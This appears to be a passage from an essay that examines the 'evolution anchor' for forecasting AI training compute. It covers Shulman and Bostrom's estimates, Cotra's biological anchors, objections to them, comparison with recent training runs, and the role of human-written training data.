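Carter himself used the date of our appearance to argue that intelligence is rare. There is no obvious reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the lifetime of a star, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we should have appeared long ago, so it is probably much longer and we were lucky. Shulman and Bostrom call the overall evidence under the self-sampling assumption (SSA) mixed, with perhaps moderate support for the view that intelligence isn't exceedingly hard to evolve. That seems fair, and it is much weaker than Moravec's "great confidence".

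### The cost of rerunning evolution

If intelligence wasn't extremely hard to evolve, simulating evolution on a computer would be one way to create it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computation this would take, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). FLOPS means FLOP per second.

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects. If each had the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, there would be 10²⁴ insect neurons alive at any time. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, which gives 10²⁵.
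2. Simulating a neuron for one second takes between about one FLOP and 10¹⁰, depending on how much detail the model includes.
3. To get through a billion years of evolution in one year, the computer has to run a billion times faster than life.

The estimate ranges from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, sustained for a year. The lower figure seems to be a mistake, because simulating 10²⁵ neurons at one FLOP per second each, 10⁹ times faster than real time, would take 10³⁴ FLOPS. Over a year, or about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, the corrected range comes to a total of 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

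The fastest supercomputer available for comparison ran at 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Ordinary computers had been getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, a century would make such a supercomputer 10¹⁵ times more powerful, bringing it to only 10³¹ FLOPS.

An engineer could avoid much of this computation, because evolution isn't directed at producing intelligence. A bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often acts against it. Much selection also acts on other things, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Shulman and Bostrom say it is unclear whether an engineer could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). A reduction of 25 would have brought the bottom of the range within reach of the fastest supercomputer when they wrote, but the top would still have needed a machine a thousand times faster. A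 reduction of 5 would have left even the bottom far out of reach. If intelligence evolves on only a small fraction of planets, the engineer would have to simulate many planets to be reasonably sure of getting it once.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, used a similar calculation in a report on when "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, and then when somebody could afford it. Since nobody knew how much computation was needed, she took six estimates from biology, known as anchors, and weighted them by how plausible she found them. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 summary on Astral Codex Ten, gives these figures.

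| Anchor | Training computation, in FLOP | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| The same, with tasks lasting hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| The same, with tasks lasting years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has information | 10³³ | 10% |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

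The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low.

The last row is the evolution anchor. Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that all the animals alive at one time perform per second. The first neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, which is roughly 10¹⁶ seconds. For the second figure she used nematodes, tiny worms of which there are about 10²¹. If each performs 10⁴ FLOP per second, together they perform 10²⁵. Therefore

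10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Counting only worms is defensible because including people would add little to the total. Cotra estimated that the brains of the 7 billion people then alive performed about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms, and for most of evolution there were hardly any people. Her total is also close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, although they started from insects.

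The product of these numbers is easy to calculate but harder to justify as an estimate of the compute needed to train a machine. Cotra's hypothesis was that our designs and training methods would be about as efficient as natural selection. Someone who finds this too pessimistic can still use 10⁴¹ as an upper bound, though most of the argument about the anchor has been over whether it is a valid one.

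### Objections to the anchor

In *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere objects that Cotra's estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so rerunning evolution would require simulating those things as well as the neurons. He doesn't know how much computation this would add. The video game Minecraft runs on about 500 billion FLOP per second, while simulating a realistic planet might be too much for any existing supercomputer.

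The comparison with existing supercomputers may exaggerate the problem, because simulating the neurons is also far beyond those machines. Sempere mentions one, built to simulate the atmosphere, that performs 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, less than a hundred-millionth of the 10²⁵ needed for the neurons. A single shared world could therefore be much more detailed than a weather forecast and still add little to the total computation.

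But a weather forecast doesn't model details such as the soil a worm burrows through. If simulating the surroundings of each of the 10²¹ nematodes took as much computation as running a game of Minecraft, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Sempere's objection is serious if the surroundings have to be simulated in detail for each animal separately. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that this is necessary, since an artificial world designed to reward abstract reasoning might select for intelligence better than a copy of nature.

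Misha Yagudin, who reviewed Sempere's essay, also questioned whether Cotra meant that anybody would literally simulate evolution. If she claimed only that our methods would be about as efficient as natural selection, the computation needed to simulate the environment matters less. It still matters a lot to anyone who treats 10⁴¹ FLOP as a guarantee of success.

That guarantee has another gap, because an engineer with 10⁴¹ FLOP would still have to decide what to search over, and could use all of it without success after choosing a worse space than evolution's. Friedberg's machine made almost no progress because small changes to its programs rarely improved them, whereas small changes to an animal's genes often leave it working. Shulman and Bostrom cite the computer scientist Eric Baum, who argues that the organisation of the genome was a valuable way of representing designs. Cotra's figure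 starts with the first neurons, and genomes are much older, so it leaves out the computation needed to produce them.

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky rejected estimates of how much computation an engineer will need that are based on how much evolution used, arguing that engineers will use it quite differently. Astral Codex Ten raises a similar worry with an imaginary Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and concludes that people will too, once they can build ships as big as the Moon.

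The pump example supports Yudkowsky's point. Its searches needed from ten to about a million trials, so the number one search needed was a very poor guide to the number another would need. This is a strong objection to a best guess but a weaker one to an upper bound, because the slowest search shows how many trials are enough, provided that the faster ones look for the same thing in the same space.

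### Six years later

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) concludes that Cotra's forecast, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, was probably about twenty years too late, mainly because she underestimated how quickly training methods would improve. She and a later forecaster assumed that effective computation (physical computation adjusted for better methods) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold.

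Yudkowsky expected AI earlier than Cotra did, partly because he thought somebody would find a new approach. Astral Codex Ten credits him with the earlier date but notes that the new approach hasn't appeared and that progress has come largely from more computation, as Cotra assumed. None of this tests the evolution anchor, since, according to the article, her forecast would barely change if it kept only the anchor for a brain-sized network trained on tasks that take hours to days.

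Actual training runs are a better test. As of September 2025, the largest published estimate of training compute was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. The evolution anchor is 2 × 10¹⁴ times as large. Later models may well have used more compute, but even a run a hundred times larger than Grok 4's would be about twelve orders of magnitude below the anchor.

The anchor assumes the methods of 2020, so part of this gap has already closed. If methods became three times as efficient each year, as the figures in Astral Codex Ten imply, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. Continued growth of 10.7-fold a year would close the rest of the gap by about 2037. I wouldn't rely much on that date, because closing the gap by then would take nearly three million times as much physical computation as Grok 4 used, and better ways to train a network on text wouldn't necessarily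 reduce the computation needed to evolve a brain.

Models trained with far less than 10⁴¹ FLOP can already write software, solve difficult mathematical problems and answer questions in most fields. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had about an even chance of completing tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

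People disagree about whether such models have human-level intelligence, partly because they mean different things by the term. Shulman and Bostrom require a system to match people in virtually all domains. METR's tasks have clear goals and easily checked results, unlike much of what people do at work. Models also don't build up experience over months as a new employee does, which Sutton regards as a fundamental limitation.

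Even so, these models are strong evidence against 10⁴¹ FLOP as a best guess. If our methods were only about as efficient as natural selection, a run that used less than a hundred-trillionth of evolution's computation shouldn't have produced anything like them. The remaining abilities could need far more computation, and progress could stall before reaching them, but the evolution anchor gives no particular reason to expect this.

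The models have less effect on the evolution anchor as an upper bound, because success with little compute is compatible with any higher limit. The soundness of the bound depends on whether intelligence was reasonably likely to evolve on Earth, whether simulating the environment would take a feasible amount of compute, and whether anyone knows what to search over. These questions will not need answers if current methods lead to human-level AI.

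### Learning from what evolution already made

A comparison between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10⁴¹ FLOP also leaves out where the training data came from. Language models learn from text written by people, whose brains evolution had already produced. A student can learn calculus from a textbook in a year, but this doesn't show that calculus was easy to invent.

Writing the text that language models are trained on took a great deal of computation. If a person takes about a second to write each token, and a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, writing the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training data took about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about thirty times the estimated computation used to train Grok 4, and it doesn't include the writers' education or the evolution of their brains.

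Language models' reliance on human writing hardly matters for a forecast. Developers already have the text, so they need to know only how much computation remains to be done. The reliance matters more to someone who takes language models as proof that intelligence is easy to find. These models show that a network can acquire many human abilities from human writing with relatively little computation, but they don't show how much computation it would take without that writing.

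A closer test of the anchor would be a system that developed human-level abilities in a simulated world without learning from human writing or recorded behaviour. Nobody has built such a system, and its designers would still have a head start on evolution because they already know about neural networks, which researchers first modelled on the brain.
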